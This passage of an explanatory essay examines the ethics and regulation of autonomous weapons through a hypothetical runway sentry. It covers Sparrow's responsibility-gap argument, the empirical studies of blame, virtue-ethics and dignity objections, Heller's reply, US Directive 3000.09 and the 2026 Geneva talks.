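Germany's official answer for traffic came from experts instead of a poll. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules let manufacturers reduce injuries in general, but bar them from considering age, sex, or physical or mental condition and from offsetting one victim against another. Under the rules, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. The commission thought a true choice between one life and another depended too much on the actual situation for anyone to standardise it or to program an answer beyond ethical dispute. A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles kept the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

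The permission to reduce injuries and the ban on offsetting look contradictory. The commission reasoned, in part, that a general program can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash. Drivers are also pedestrians on other days. That reasoning doesn't apply to the runway, where a sentry that fires after a single alarm makes the crew safer but endangers children, who never fly and so don't share the benefit.

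If the rules for traffic accidents were applied to the sentry anyway, they would forbid it to count years of life, which earlier kept it from shooting the child to defend the crew of 20. It also couldn't spare the child for being young. But the ban on offsetting would rule out the argument that the shot is right because 1.45 lives are more than one, and the harmless child has no part in the danger. The child with the missile does have a part in it, and the traffic rules don't cover attackers.

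In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. The court found no such offence to human dignity if only the attackers were aboard, since they had chosen to create the danger and could avert it. That reasoning would not clearly apply to a child whom armed men have forced to the runway, because the child did not choose to create the danger.

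### Who answers for the child's death

All of this assumes that a program with the right values would be acceptable. In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Sparrow (2007) objects to handing the decision to a machine, whatever its program contains. His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when no one is answerable treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.

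Sparrow considers an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could be charged in the pilot's place.

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, they could not have predicted its choice either, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
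- The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as an artillery officer does with shells that may land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would be paying for a decision that someone, or something, else made.
- The machine cannot be punished, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that we would take seriously.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, counts this among the most popular arguments against such weapons in principle.

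Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers. A child can aim and choose, so the adults who sent the child don't fully control what happens, yet the child isn't responsible enough to punish. The comparison fits the aircrew case well. If armed men forced the child to the fence, perhaps nobody could justly blame either the machine or that child, and the adults who are responsible are all elsewhere.

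But the argument is weaker against the sentry than against the imaginary aircraft. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and a sentry with a fixed threshold is one of these. The officer who sets it to fire at a *p* of 0.11 can work out beforehand that most of the children it shoots after one alarm will be harmless. When one of them dies, the officer can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The argument is stronger against a sentry whose weights come from training that nobody can inspect.

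Other philosophers deny that there is a gap at all, which is the thesis of *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook. The military version of this reply holds that commanders must keep the responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) calls it inalienable and warns against treating legal compliance as a substitute for judgment. It also borrows from Walzer the idea that leaders must bear a moral burden even for a justified killing. This says where responsibility ought to lie, but Sparrow questioned whether it would be fair to put it there, and commanders' willingness to accept blame doesn't give them control.

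Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whom people blame by turning Sparrow's story into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends out an aircraft whose pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human called Woods in half the versions and an AI called EMEX2 in the rest. Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both cases. They were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

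Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, similarly found in a different setting that blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whether the agents were people or machines. So Sparrow may have been wrong to expect people to resist blaming a robot. That would make the problem worse, because if the public blames the sentry, the officer who chose the threshold may escape some of the blame they deserve.

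### Whether it is disrespectful

Sparrow later added an objection about respect that would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. He draws on Nagel's idea that an attack must respond to something about the person attacked. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, this relationship between two people seems to be missing, and nobody in particular has decided that this person should die.

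But familiar weapons have the same feature. An officer who launches a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually has no idea who is there. Sparrow concedes this and appeals to convention instead. Armies may kill their enemies horribly but may not mutilate the corpses, even though a corpse feels nothing, because people understand mutilation as contempt. If people generally understand sending a robot to kill in the same way, it expresses contempt too.

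The objection therefore depends on public opinion, which was mixed in the surveys. Bigman and Gray's participants disliked machines deciding, while most of Malle's were ready to say what the machine should do and wanted it to launch. If people got used to armed robots, as they have to cruise missiles, the convention could fade, and the objection with it. Sparrow could answer that some kind of respect would still be due. But a child's parents might care more about whether the sentry was likely to fire than about what firing expressed.

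### Calculation and judgment

Elke Schwarz, who sees the trolley problem as an early form of algorithmic reasoning, objects instead that treating ethics as something to compute makes the machine look like a better decision maker, because it computes faster, and makes slow human deliberation look like a defect. The choice is then limited to what the program can represent. The sentry compares firing with holding fire, but it has no variable for whether the army should be landing aircraft beside a village or fighting there.

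That fairly describes how engineers treat a problem, but people who refuse to calculate still make the trade-off. The guards in the earlier example made it without ever deciding how to weigh the lives against each other.

Virtue ethicists object to programming the choice for another reason. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can reduce what a good person knows to a code. However carefully the rules are written, applying them mechanically will be plainly wrong in some cases. Every rule favored firing at the three tanks, but Campbell waited. On this view, Campbell saw what the situation called for, a skill that comes from upbringing and practice.

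Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this to autonomous weapons in 2015, and added an argument that doesn't depend on codes. They argue that even a machine that always made the right choice would not make it for the right reasons, or for any reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets because of orders, and is indifferent to the people killed. Many people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to fight, even one with a perfect record.

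Machine learning weakens the first argument because a trained network doesn't follow a list of rules, though it has trouble with unfamiliar cases for other reasons. It doesn't affect the second argument, which is about motives, but how much that argument should count is a separate question. If the indifferent soldier would shoot 2 harmless children and the decent one would shoot 42, unease about motives seems a poor reason to send the decent one.

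Soldiers who let a machine make hard choices may also lose the ability to make them, and will then be less prepared when no machine is available. The Australian Army Research Centre discusses this concern, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling", in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*. It is a prediction, but it matters for every proposal to keep a human in charge of the sentry. An officer who has watched the sentry handle 1,000 alarms without intervening may be poorly prepared to overrule it on the next one.

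### Heller's reply

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, thinks these objections rest on too generous a view of human beings. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised combatant who recognises the enemy's humanity, deliberates and kills reluctantly. Real soldiers often shoot by trained reflex, or from too far away to see anyone. Fear, anger and mental shortcuts distort their decisions, so in his view a human decision is not necessarily a considered one.

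This argument is persuasive about dignity. If dignity requires a careful decision about each person killed, artillery has been violating it for centuries. The argument also weakens the virtue objection, since very few armies can post someone like Campbell at every gate. It is less effective against Sparrow's point about responsibility, because a court can try even a thoughtless soldier.

Suppose human guards would shoot 100 harmless children over the 1,000 alarms, while the sentry with two sensors would shoot 42. A utilitarian would choose the sentry. Sparrow answers that nobody may excuse negligent killing by pointing to others who kill more, and that we should demand perfection in avoiding harm to innocent people, even if soldiers rarely achieve it. If the villagers preferred the sentry, their preference would not amount to consent, because both options threaten them.

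That answer is not enough to support Sparrow's conclusion. An army that stationed the guards instead would also know roughly how many children the guards would shoot. If perfection is the standard, neither the guards nor the sentry meets it, and the 58 children who would live if the army used the sentry are a good reason to prefer the sentry. The standard does rule out using the sentry when the army could avoid the choice, for instance by moving the landings.

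### The duty to spare soldiers

Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armies have a duty, and not just permission, to use remotely piloted drones. He reasoned that a commander who orders someone to do something worthwhile must not expose that person to a deadly risk that does nothing for the task. A bomb disposal squad with a good robot shouldn't send a technician, and likewise an army shouldn't send a pilot if a drone can do the job as well.

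A sentry can stand at the fence in place of a guard whom a sniper might kill, but the duty to use the safer method applies only under two conditions that Strawser set. The method must not violate the demands of justice, and it must do the job as well. If the sentry shoots more harmless children than a guard would, it meets neither condition. The duty therefore can't settle the dispute about delegation, because it applies only once someone has shown that the machine treats the people it aims at no worse than a guard would.

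It also gives little reason to choose one threshold over another, because replacing the guard removes the guard's risk at any setting from 0.11 to 0.9. The remaining risk to the crew does depend on the setting, and Kasher and Yadlin disagreed with Margalit and Walzer about whether soldiers should bear such a risk for the sake of someone like the child.

### The American directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It also requires realistic testing, and people who use the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

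Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against objects like incoming missiles. The sentry fires on people and no operator can respond in time, so it would need both reviews unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived them for urgent military need.

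The directive's requirement depends mostly on the word "appropriate", whose meaning varies with circumstances. A commander who enters a threshold of either 0.11 or 0.9 before the aircraft's approach has exercised human judgment. The directive therefore requires neither Bentham's approach nor Kant's, and it excludes a purely utilitarian program only indirectly, through the law of war.

### The decision in Geneva

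International rules are at an earlier stage. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. In 2019 they endorsed a list of guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. This matches Sparrow's view that a machine cannot be held responsible, but the principle does not specify which human should be.

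The states met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider a possible basis for a future instrument, as Travers (2026) described it in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. On 21 November they agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that the states did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

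Others were less impressed. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. The two descriptions are compatible, since the experts have a text to write but no government has promised to be bound by it.

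The decision doesn't prescribe an ethical theory, and the eventual text probably won't either. The convention works by consensus, so any wording has to be acceptable to governments that disagree about ethics and much else. Draft language from the expert group's earlier work called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase. A text could still restrict the sentry without choosing an ethical theory, for example by forbidding machines to select people as targets or by limiting where and for how long they may operate. Until states agree on such limits, each army will set its own firing threshold within the law of war, and no international rule will require it to publish that threshold.
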